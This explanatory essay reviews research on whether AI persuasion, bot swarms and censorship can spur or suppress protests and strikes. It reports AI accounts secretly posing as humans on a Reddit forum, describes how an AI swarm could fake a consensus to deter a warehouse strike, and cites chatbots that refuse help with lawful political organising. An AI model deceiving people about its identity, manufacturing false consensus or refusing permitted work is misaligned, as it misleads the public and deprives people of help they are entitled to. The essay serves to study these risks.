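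The human persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. This may be the most important limit for collective action, because people often join a protest with, or because of, someone they know. A text from a workmate saying "I'm going, are you?" might do more to get someone to a protest than a long list of facts about their employer's profits. In the experiments, AI was better than a human stranger at changing opinions, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could be better than a friend.

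All the contests took place in writing, and nobody has yet run the same contest aloud. Writing suits an AI that can produce 294 words at once, while human debaters speak much faster than they type and can see in a meeting when someone has stopped listening. The chat software may have put the humans at a further disadvantage by stopping them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the medium may matter less than one would expect.

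The experiments measured people's opinions about policies. They didn't measure how many others people expected to see at a protest, or how many would have to be there before they joined, although either can determine whether a protest happens.

### Claims about future systems

Some people worry about AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, such as a soldier into firing on a crowd or an official into handing over a password. The experiments neither support this nor rule it out. An average shift of 13 points on rail fares is a much weaker effect. But the last of the expert experiments ended in May 2026, so they provide no direct evidence about later models, and researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk participants into doing serious harm.

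Past experiments are an unreliable guide to how persuasive AI will become. The best-performing model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points, and the newer models in the expert study moved them by about 13. These figures suggest slow progress, but only weakly, because the two studies used different issues, instructions and control groups. There may also be a limit to how far any argument can move a person's opinion in a quarter of an hour. Psychologists have proposed such limits, but nobody knows where they would lie for AI.

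Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that models with 100 times the computing power of those available in 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. But a forecast based on computing power could easily be too low, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed by slightly more than that with no increase in size.

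## Whether AI can move people to act, or to stay at home

Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions, but a strike or protest needs people to act. A worker can agree with all of a union's demands and still go to work on the day of the strike. The best evidence on action comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Many more people signed, but most of the increase came from people who already agreed with the petition. This is good evidence that AI can mobilise people when acting is easy, but much weaker evidence that it could talk people out of acting, which a government or employer facing a strike would want.

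### Signing a real petition

The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The petitions came from campaigning organisations and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. One, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition, which Chinese local governments have bought to control unrest.

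Each participant rated their support for one petition and then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the model to persuade the person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants could then sign the petition by entering their full name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

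The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The larger effect in the second experiment doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in the six months between them, because the instructions and some of the petitions also changed.

Effects seem to have been smaller when acting took money or effort. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and the AI raised the average gift by 8p. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this gain was no longer distinguishable from chance when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

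The second experiment compared eight ways of getting people to sign:

| What the AI did | Rise in the share who signed (points) |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the methods below | 23.7 |
| Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Led the person from shared values to a firm pledge | 20.6 |
| Stirred up empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Described the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
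| Asked the person to imagine regretting not having acted | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Explained what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Gave facts about the issue | 16.2 |

All eight worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, as the sceptics argue, a campaign's main difficulty may be getting people into the conversation at all.

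### Why a change of opinion may not lead to action

Giving facts about the issue was the least effective way to get signatures but among the most effective ways to change opinions. The first experiment found something similar. Instructions to give facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively).

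The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight methods in the second. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight methods also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to find.

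The evidence about facts is stronger. Across the same 15 combinations, how much people felt they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with how much their opinions changed, but −0.15 with signing. It therefore seems fairly likely that giving people many facts changes their opinions without doing much extra to make them act. It is less clear that opinion and action are unrelated in general, because these correlations compare methods, not people. A person whose opinion changed might still have become more likely to sign.

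The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and it increased signing mainly among people who had. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they checked that the difference didn't arise simply because supporters had little room left to move up the opinion scale. The pattern makes sense, because someone who already dislikes how farms treat pigs doesn't need another fact about pigs but might sign if asked to do it now.

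This affects how much we can learn about collective action from the contests with champion debaters. The AI seems to have won those contests by making more factual claims, which may not help much in getting people to a picket line. But AI also beat professional canvassers at raising donations, so its advantage over people probably isn't limited to changing opinions.

Signing a petition, like donating, is still very different from striking. It takes a minute, carries little risk in the UK and has some value even if few others sign.

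### Whether people join because others are joining

In Granovetter's threshold model, people become more willing to protest as more other people protest. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016 and found the opposite.

A week before the march, students at a Hong Kong university said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the other students in the study did. They could earn a small bonus for an accurate guess. The true figure was 17 per cent. On the day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after it they asked everyone who had gone. The study's percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

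| Student's guess | Marched, not told the true figure | Marched, told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had expected became 2.1 points less likely to march themselves. Those who learned that fewer people planned to march became 6.4 points more likely to do so.

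Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The fall in the first group could be chance, since a difference that large would appear about one time in 13 if the information had no effect. The rise in the second group is less likely to be chance. Students reported their own attendance, but the researchers found no sign that students hid comparably sensitive views, such as support for Hong Kong's independence, when asked directly.

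Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Some students may have left the work to others, as Olson's theory predicts. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to lead to a government crackdown. And marching in a small crowd may show commitment better. Among the marchers, those who had learned that the crowd would be smaller than they expected had friends with more extreme political views.

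The threshold model may still hold for other protests. The July march was an annual event, in a city that still protected people's rights to associate and speak. The researchers think that a single protest that ends with either the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement may be different, because people may want the safety of a large crowd. The Leipzig protests of October 1989 look more like that kind. Also, the experiment tested news about other students in general, and most students probably already knew whether their close friends were going.

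The same true message from an AI could therefore help one movement and harm another. Suppose an AI agent privately asked 10,000 people whether they would march and then told them all that 6,000 had said yes. In a dictatorship, this might give people the confidence to come. In a movement like Hong Kong's in 2016, some might decide that 6,000 was enough without them. A government facing such a movement might reduce turnout more by predicting a large march than by claiming that nobody would go.

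### Whether easier coordination matters more than opinion

Russia provides evidence that protest can grow without people turning against the government. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether wider use of VK, the country's dominant social network, led to more protests in some cities than in others after fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011.

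Cities with many VK users may have differed from other cities in other ways, such as having more students, so the researchers used an accident of VK's history instead of a simple comparison. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006 and invited students at his university in St Petersburg to join. Friends and relatives in those students' home cities then joined too, which gave these cities a head start that was still visible in 2011. The home cities of students who had attended the university a few years earlier or later did not get this head start. The researchers estimated that 10 per cent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

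Yet VK seems to have made people more favourable to the government. In cities with more users, the government's side won a larger share of the vote, and people surveyed a few weeks before the election were less likely to say they were ready to protest. A researcher who had measured only opinions would have predicted fewer protests.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK increased protests mainly by making it easier for people to coordinate. Its effect grew with the size of the city and appeared only once VK use passed a certain level. Protests were also less common where users were split between VK and Facebook, although this was clear only in larger cities. People discussed the fraud widely on both networks, so the split probably did little to stop them from learning about it, but it would have made arranging a protest together harder.

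The main estimates became too imprecise to be useful after the researchers corrected an error in their data. Their 2023 correction, *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, reports that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. This had distorted two of the factors they adjusted for, each city's distance from Moscow and from St Petersburg. With the correct distances, the students' home cities no longer clearly predicted VK use.

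The researchers' explanation is that the two corrected distances rise and fall almost exactly together, so a statistical model has trouble separating them. When they used only one of the distances, or used driving distances instead, they got results much like the original ones. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the home cities of Durov's fellow students still predicted protests with the corrected distances. But a result that depends on such choices deserves less confidence, and the figures of 4.6 points and 19 per cent are best treated as rough.

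The Russian and Hong Kong results may be compatible, because VK could give users several kinds of information at once: when and where to meet, what had happened in the election, and how many others were coming. Knowing how many are coming can keep some people at home, but people can hardly join a protest without knowing where to go. AI that helps with meeting places, lifts and translation therefore seems more reliably useful to organisers than AI that predicts the size of the crowd. A powerful actor might hinder a protest more by disrupting those arrangements than by arguing with the organisers.

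### Talking people out of acting

The fear that persuasive AI could protect the powerful from collective action depends largely on whether AI can persuade people not to act. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that tested whether AI could discourage people from voting or protesting, though one may exist elsewhere. The petition and donation experiments don't show whether it can, because in all of them the AI encouraged people to act.

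The nearest studies don't fill this gap either. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) tested messages that urged people to vote, not to stay at home, and the voters were simulated by language models. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that political outreach designed to persuade made people in the UK less willing to participate, while a similar fall in the US could have been due to chance. But "participate" here probably means taking part in the outreach itself, not voting or protesting. People in both countries also felt that persuasive outreach threatened their freedom, the reaction that Jedlička expects to make obvious attempts at influence backfire.

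This has not been tested directly, but there are reasons to expect demobilisation to be easier than mobilisation. Staying at home takes no effort, and a little doubt about whether a march is safe may be enough to keep someone there. That doubt needs to last only until the march is over. In the petition experiments, the AI also had most influence on the actions of people who were already sympathetic, and a campaign to stop a protest would target people who already sympathise with the protesters.

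There are also reasons to expect that persuading people to stay at home would be harder than persuading them to act. Those who would otherwise turn up are likely to be more committed than those who only agree with the cause, and some will have promised friends that they would go. There may also be few of them to dissuade. Among the Hong Kong students, 17 per cent planned to march, but only about 3 per cent did. Persuading all of those marchers to stay at home would have lowered turnout by only about 3 points, whereas the AI raised signing by an average of about 13 points in one petition experiment and 20 in the other.

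Hong Kong also shows how people may be kept at home without being persuaded of anything. Organisers had expected 100,000 people at the march, but only about 26,000 came. That morning, Lam Wing-kee, a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had arrested and later let return, announced that he wouldn't lead it as planned because he feared for his safety. Cantoni and colleagues think this may explain the low turnout, in which case threats against one man kept many thousands of people away.

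Researchers could study demobilisation safely by starting with a minor event. They could recruit people who have signed up for a public meeting about local rents and have an AI give half of them true reasons to skip it, such as its length. The other half would chat about something unrelated. If about half of the people who sign up normally attend, roughly 1,600 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a fall in attendance of 5 percentage points. The study would not show how people respond when they risk arrest, but it would provide what seems to be the first estimate of the effect.

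### How much slack a movement has

Even if AI could keep a few people at home, the effect on a protest would depend on who else was ready to take their place. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, each person joins once a certain number of others have, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. If the person with threshold 10 stays at home, for instance, the crowd stops at 10, because the next person won't join until 11 others have.

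Now suppose the crowd still has 100 people, but two at each threshold from 0 to 49. No single absence can stop the rest from joining. If one of the two people with threshold 10 stays at home, the other still joins, because the 20 people with lower thresholds are already in the square. The two people with threshold 11 join next, and so on until 99 people have joined.

The difference between the two crowds can be measured. Let N(r) be the number of people willing to join once r others have done so, including those who have joined already. The crowd grows beyond r only if N(r) is greater than r, so its slack at that point is

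N(r) − r.

The slack at r is the number of willing people who would have to stay at home for the crowd to stop at r or sooner. In the original crowd, N(r) = r + 1, so the slack is always 1. In the second crowd, N(r) = 2(r + 1) for any r up to 49, so the slack is r + 2. The second crowd never starts if the two people who would act first stay at home. For it to stop at 10 or sooner, 12 of the first 22 people would have to stay at home.

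Suppose an AI campaign talks to everyone the night before and persuades a random 1 in 20 to stay at home, whatever the others do. In the original crowd, average turnout falls from 100 to about 19, because the first absence stops everyone who would have joined after that person. In the second crowd, about 95 people still turn up. That crowd fails to grow in fewer than 1 in 300 cases, usually because the two people who would have acted first both stay at home.

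The same weak persuasion could therefore ruin one protest and barely affect another. Real movements can probably lose more people than the original crowd could and still grow, but they may not be able to lose many at the start, when only a few people are willing to go first. Keeping a few hundred people at home would hardly have mattered by the time 70,000 gathered in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, but it might have mattered in early September if they were the ones willing to go first.

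Organisers can build slack by recruiting more people than they need at each stage, especially people willing to act early. The petition experiments suggest that AI could help with this, because it was good at getting people to take a small step when they already agreed with the cause. It is less clear whether AI could also find people willing to take the first risky step.

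## Whether machine-made voices can hide what people really think

People often judge how many others would join a protest by what strangers write online. With AI, one operator can pose as thousands of strangers. A government or company might use this to prevent a protest or strike without becoming more popular.

Correcting people's beliefs about one another can change their behaviour, and the Chinese government has tried to control what people learn about one another. There is far less evidence on whether AI accounts can distort these beliefs on a large scale.

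### When people are wrong about one another

An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows how a mistaken belief about what others think can hold people back. By custom, husbands there usually made the final decision on whether their wives worked outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. About 87 per cent were in favour, but most men guessed too low.

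The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. About four months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home and to have had an interview.

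Nobody had argued with these men about women's work, so they probably acted differently because they had less disapproval to fear. In Hong Kong, however, students who learned that more people planned to march than they had expected became, if anything, less likely to go. One difference is that a student could leave the marching to others, while a Saudi husband gained little when other men's wives found jobs. Mistaken beliefs about others may therefore prevent action most where people mainly fear disapproval or punishment, as in a dictatorship where people hide their views.

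However, signing up for a job service is much safer than defying a government. The men also had good reason to trust the figure, since it came from people in the same room. Someone judging public opinion from social media doesn't have that assurance.

### How fakes can weaken a true signal

Suppose a nurse would join a protest against her country's ruler only if she thought it more likely than not that most people opposed him. She starts by putting the chance of that at 0.3. She expects loud opposition to appear online with probability 0.8 if most people oppose him and 0.2 if they don't. When she sees loud opposition, Bayes' rule raises her belief to

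0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

so she joins. Now suppose that bots often pose as opponents of the ruler, so that loud opposition appears with probability 0.7 even when most people don't oppose him. If the nurse knows this, her belief rises only to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.33,

and she stays at home. The opposition she saw may have been real, and the bots haven't changed her opinion of the ruler. But she can't learn much from loud opposition that would probably have appeared anyway.

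Censorship affects her differently. Suppose there are no bots, but censors block loud opposition half the time, whether or not most people oppose the ruler.

| | Her belief if she sees loud opposition | Her belief if she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Bots pose as opponents | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Censors block half of it | 0.63 | 0.22 |

Censorship makes a citizen see opposition less often, though any that gets past the censors is as convincing as before, whereas bots make her see it more often but it no longer convinces her.

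Even if there are no bots, the government could persuade the nurse that foreign bots would produce loud criticism whatever people really thought. She would then make the same calculation and reach 0.33. But if there are bots and she doesn't suspect them, she will still reach 0.63, in some cases when most people support the ruler. Fake opponents that nobody knew about could therefore help to start a protest. A ruler who wanted to use them to keep people at home would need the public to know, or at least suspect, that they were there.

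### What AI swarms might add

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that AI could fake agreement far more convincingly than older bots can. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

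Older botnets mostly repeated a script, so software could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of AI-run accounts used to prevent a warehouse strike could be much harder to spot. One account might have spent a year posting about football and night shifts, and another about a bad back and a new grandson. On different days, each might mention that nobody on their shift plans to walk out. If one wording got hostile replies, the operator's software could try another. A worker who read four such posts would think they came from workers at four different depots, even though one operator ran all the accounts.

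Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus. They argue that people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and that a crowd's judgement is valuable only when its members judge independently. But a synthetic consensus could also convince a worker who still wants the strike that it has no chance.

Much of this is a forecast, but the researchers document that AI deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and that language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments. They also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training AI models. If so, it could eventually cause chatbots to misrepresent what people believe.

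The swarm's effect on society is the speculative part, and Schroeder and colleagues call their account of it a set of "conditional claims". In their main historical example, Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI would reduce. But cheaper writing wouldn't by itself reach more people. The Russian result also covers only people's own opinions and turnout, so it doesn't rule out an effect on what they believed about one another.

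Swarms may also take some time to become fully autonomous. The *Science* article predicts that people will steer them in the near term, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers Africa, predicts mixed teams of people and AI because effective campaigns still depend on local networks. Simpler versions already exist. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a documented case of botnets that run on language models, and a test in which older bot detectors became less accurate against a simulated botnet of this kind.

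### What China's censors and hidden commenters did

China's government controlled these signals long before it had chatbots. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them. They then checked which posts had disappeared and compared them with the posts that remained in each of 85 topic areas.

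Chinese censors were no more likely to delete posts that criticised the state, even viciously, than other posts. They concentrated on posts that reflected or encouraged collective action, whatever opinion the posts expressed. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, the share of posts deleted rose by 27 percentage points on average when discussion surged around an event that might bring people together. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about such events, whether the posts supported or attacked the state, compared with about 10 per cent on other topics. Deletions fell slightly during surges about policy or other news. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 set off a burst of posts and a sharp rise in deletions.

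Readers learn that many people are talking about an arrest even from posts that defend it. A government worried about common knowledge has reason to hide that.

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) questions this finding by pointing to official consultations, in which the government invites comment on its policies. Censors might tolerate criticism that the government has asked for and still delete criticism it hasn't. That would make the state less tolerant than it looks, but it wouldn't explain why censors deleted posts that supported the state.

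The government also adds posts of its own. For years, journalists and scholars believed that it hired up to 2 million people, known as the "50c party", to pose as ordinary citizens and argue with its critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this using emails leaked by an anonymous blogger from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The 2,341 emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained 43,757 posts that workers had written on the government's behalf.

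Most of these posts praised China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and almost none argued with anyone. They came in coordinated bursts. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to collective action. They estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide, but they extrapolated that total from one district, so it is less certain than the content of the leaked posts.

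Distraction has an advantage over argument here, because arguing against a protest reminds readers of it. The leaked posts show what the government intended, but not how many protests it prevented, if any.

They also suggest that AI may add less to this tactic than it first appears. Patriotic slogans don't require a persuasive writer, and a state that can already produce hundreds of millions of posts has little need for a cheaper way to make more. AI would matter more for posts that take effort, such as a year of believable small talk from an invented colleague. It would also help companies and small governments that can't employ thousands of writers.

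### What happened when AI accounts joined human groups

The nearest thing to a real test of hidden AI accounts took place between November 2024 and March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. It caused a scandal, and Reddit banned the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts.

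In 43 per cent of the comments, the AI claimed a personal or professional identity. In about 16 per cent, it appealed to what a wider group supposedly believed or expected, the tactic closest to faking a consensus. The accounts posted for four months, so hidden AI can evidently take part in a busy forum for months. But the 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together and couldn't have made a thread look unanimous. Jaidka and Ahmed also studied only what the AI wrote and did not measure what readers came to believe about one another.

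Another experiment suggests that AI participants can prevent a group from settling on a shared way of speaking. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a game in which randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how far the whole group had converged.

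| Share of AI agents in the group | Agreement at the end, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

When groups included only a few AI agents, the AI mostly adapted to the people. When a third or half of the group was AI, neither side adapted enough and the group converged poorly. At 75 per cent, people adopted the AI's terms, describing a shape as a set of triangles when they might otherwise have called it a sitting rabbit. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but they adopted it as it became more common.

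A movement also needs shared terms, such as a slogan or an agreed place to meet, and these agents disrupted agreement without being told to. When the agents were told to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by about another 10 per cent. Still, the participants had no stake in what they called the shape, and a third of everyone they talked to was AI. A swarm would rarely make up that much of the people someone talks to, although it might in a small online group. With a weaker model, groups that were one-third AI agreed about as well as groups with few agents.

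*Echoes of Norms* (2026) studied people who watched a chatbot reply to hate speech online. They often found its arguments shallow, yet many took its presence as a sign of what the community considered acceptable. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a bot can affect people's sense of the norms without being persuasive, even when they know it is a bot.

Simpler signals of approval seem to do little. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Reddit users received symbolic awards from either a human-looking account or an obvious bot. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group, the awards didn't make people more active. People posted slightly less when the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, but with many comparisons, this could be due to chance. The researchers avoided politics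 and warn that more sophisticated bots that imitate conversation might have more influence.

Simulations can't settle this question. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the *Science* article, models influence campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents. But its simulated citizens change their beliefs according to a rule the researchers choose beforehand, and the paper doesn't estimate real-world persuasion.

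A better test would ask real people what they think others believe. Researchers could adapt the design of *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which participants discuss a topic with three AI agents. In one version, the agents change sides one after another until they form a new majority. The experiment recorded participants' own opinions and confidence. For example, researchers could mix AI accounts with volunteers in a private forum and ask the volunteers to predict the result of their own secret vote. If the predictions shifted but the vote didn't, the AI would have hidden what people thought without persuading them. The researchers could then see whether fewer people were willing to sign a public letter.

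### When people suspect everyone

People who know about fake accounts may start to doubt real ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because learning that a campaign was fake can confuse people as much as the campaign itself.

The Twitter accounts that people suspected of being bots were mostly established accounts of fairly ordinary people. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed almost 1.2 million checks that people made between September 2020 and June 2023 using Botometer, a free service that scored how automated an account looked. The analysis excluded bulk searches by researchers and software. The typical account checked was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical account on the platform. Only 4.4 per cent of the checked accounts were less than about a month old.

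That suspicion had some basis, since accounts that drew collective suspicion had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. But a public accusation can help the accuser even if it is false. Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people on Twitter increasingly call others bots to discredit them in political arguments.

People in China seem to have misjudged what fabricated government posts look like. King and colleagues examined 128 posts whose writers other users had accused of posting for the government as members of the 50c party. About 65 per cent of these posts argued about politics or taunted foreign countries. Only 5 per cent were cheerleading, although most posts the government actually fabricated were of that kind. The accused included a comedian and a lawyer. The accusers were probably mistaking sincere supporters of the government for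 its employees, which would make the government seem less popular than it was.

General distrust can therefore hurt rulers too, because nobody believes their fake supporters either. It helps a ruler whom people already assume to be popular, but it can't do much for one whom everybody already believes to be hated. The nurse who starts at 0.3 needs evidence before she will protest, so she stays at home if she trusts nothing she reads. Someone who already puts the chance at 0.6 would protest without further evidence.

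### How people could find out, and what it would cost them

One answer is to rely on evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose the bots have held the nurse's belief that most people oppose the ruler to 0.33, and she then walks past a public meeting and finds it packed. If a packed hall is four times as likely when most people oppose the ruler, her belief rises to 0.66, slightly higher than the online signal alone would once have taken it. This works only if she learns something new from the crowd, which she doesn't if everyone came because of the same fake posts.

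People lose their anonymity when they meet in person. An account under a false name may hide a dissident from the police, but the police can recognize people who gather in a hall or a square, especially where the authorities use facial recognition. Somebody also has to tell people about the meeting, often online.

Trusted organisations can reveal a group's overall opinion without exposing individual members. A union can hold a secret ballot and announce that 80 per cent voted to strike, so members learn what their colleagues think. The researchers in Riyadh did much the same for each roomful of men. But a union needs a list of members, which the authorities might seize, and its leaders are easier to threaten than thousands of strangers. Schroeder and colleagues expect distrust to push people into private groups, which could improve trust among members but leave them knowing less about everyone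 else.

A technical answer is proof of personhood, which lets users show that a human is behind an account. *Personhood credentials*, by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a version that protects privacy. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. When that person joins a website, their phone sends a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. The proof includes a tag that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. The site can therefore refuse a second account, but two sites can't compare tags to find out that they share a user.

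Verifying users' identities would make it much harder for one operator to run a thousand accounts. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also warn that rules requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest letting verified people post anonymously.

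Even a perfect system would prove only that a person exists, not that they mean what they post. China's hidden commenters were people, and many could have passed the check. Real supporters can also post AI-written messages from their own accounts, a practice that Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. The system would also be least reliable in the countries where people most needed it, because a government that controlled the credentials could give its own workers extra ones and refuse them to its critics.

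Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms instead look for accounts that act together suspiciously. They acknowledge that real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and that operators could train swarms to imitate those bursts. A platform that deleted every burst that looked coordinated might remove much of what China's censors remove. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional warning labels, which would at least leave the posts visible. But if a label wrongly marked a real call to protest as a swarm's work, readers would have the same reason to ignore the call as the nurse had to ignore the opposition she saw online.

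## Whether states can use AI to shape a culture

If citizens were content with their government's rule, or found protest shameful, the government would have little need to argue them out of each strike. Governments tried to instill these attitudes with textbooks, censorship and propaganda long before chatbots existed. Studies of those efforts found modest changes in attitudes and mostly no measurable change in political action. The main exception is crude propaganda in China, which made people less willing to protest even though it lowered their opinion of the government.

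AI gives states new ways to try to shape a culture. State-controlled media already affects chatbots' answers, and some chatbots often refuse to help with lawful political organising. But the studies that found this examined the chatbots' output and didn't test whether those answers or refusals make users less willing to resist.

### What new textbooks changed in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced a new high-school politics course that the government had designed to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces started in different years, and pupils who entered high school just before the change studied entirely different textbooks from those who entered a year later. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and used the staggered timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from the effects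 of age and home province.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They also saw China as more democratic and were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These effects were about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile. The books didn't change students' trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so they seem to have improved views of the government in particular. The government also wanted the books to make students more favourable to environmental protection, but they didn't.

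The students could read other views online and probably knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught them. The effect was still about as large among those who had left school some years earlier as among the newest students. A single conversation with a chatbot loses most of its effect within months, but these students had studied the books for three years and taken exams on them.

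Cantoni and colleagues found no clear effect on political behaviour. Students who had used the new books were slightly more likely to vote, plan to vote or take part in political organisations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Students in Beijing also have few opportunities to do these things, which are a poor guide to whether someone would protest. In a separate survey of older people across Asia, those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay taxes. However, people who are doing well may both trust officials more and have less reason to protest, so the survey doesn't show that greater trust would stop the students from protesting.

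### Why free access to foreign news changed so little

Blocking a foreign newspaper should matter most if people want to read it. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, a field experiment later published in the *American Economic Review*. They gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given access never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

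The researchers also gave some students incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. These students kept reading after the incentives ended, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment finished. Fear of the government therefore probably wasn't the main reason that other students hadn't visited the sites. They seem to have underestimated how useful the news would be.

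Reading it changed their views considerably. They knew more about events that the government censors, expected the economy to do worse, and were more sceptical of the government. Chen and Yang ranked students on all these outcomes together and found that access and encouragement had moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. More of them planned to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to protest. A few students planning to leave Beijing did not threaten the Chinese government as mass flight had threatened East Germany's.

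The students also passed on little of what they learned. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that, at this rate, China's censorship could survive even if many more students got free access. But if all students got both free access and encouragement, enough would read the news for it to reach the entire student population.

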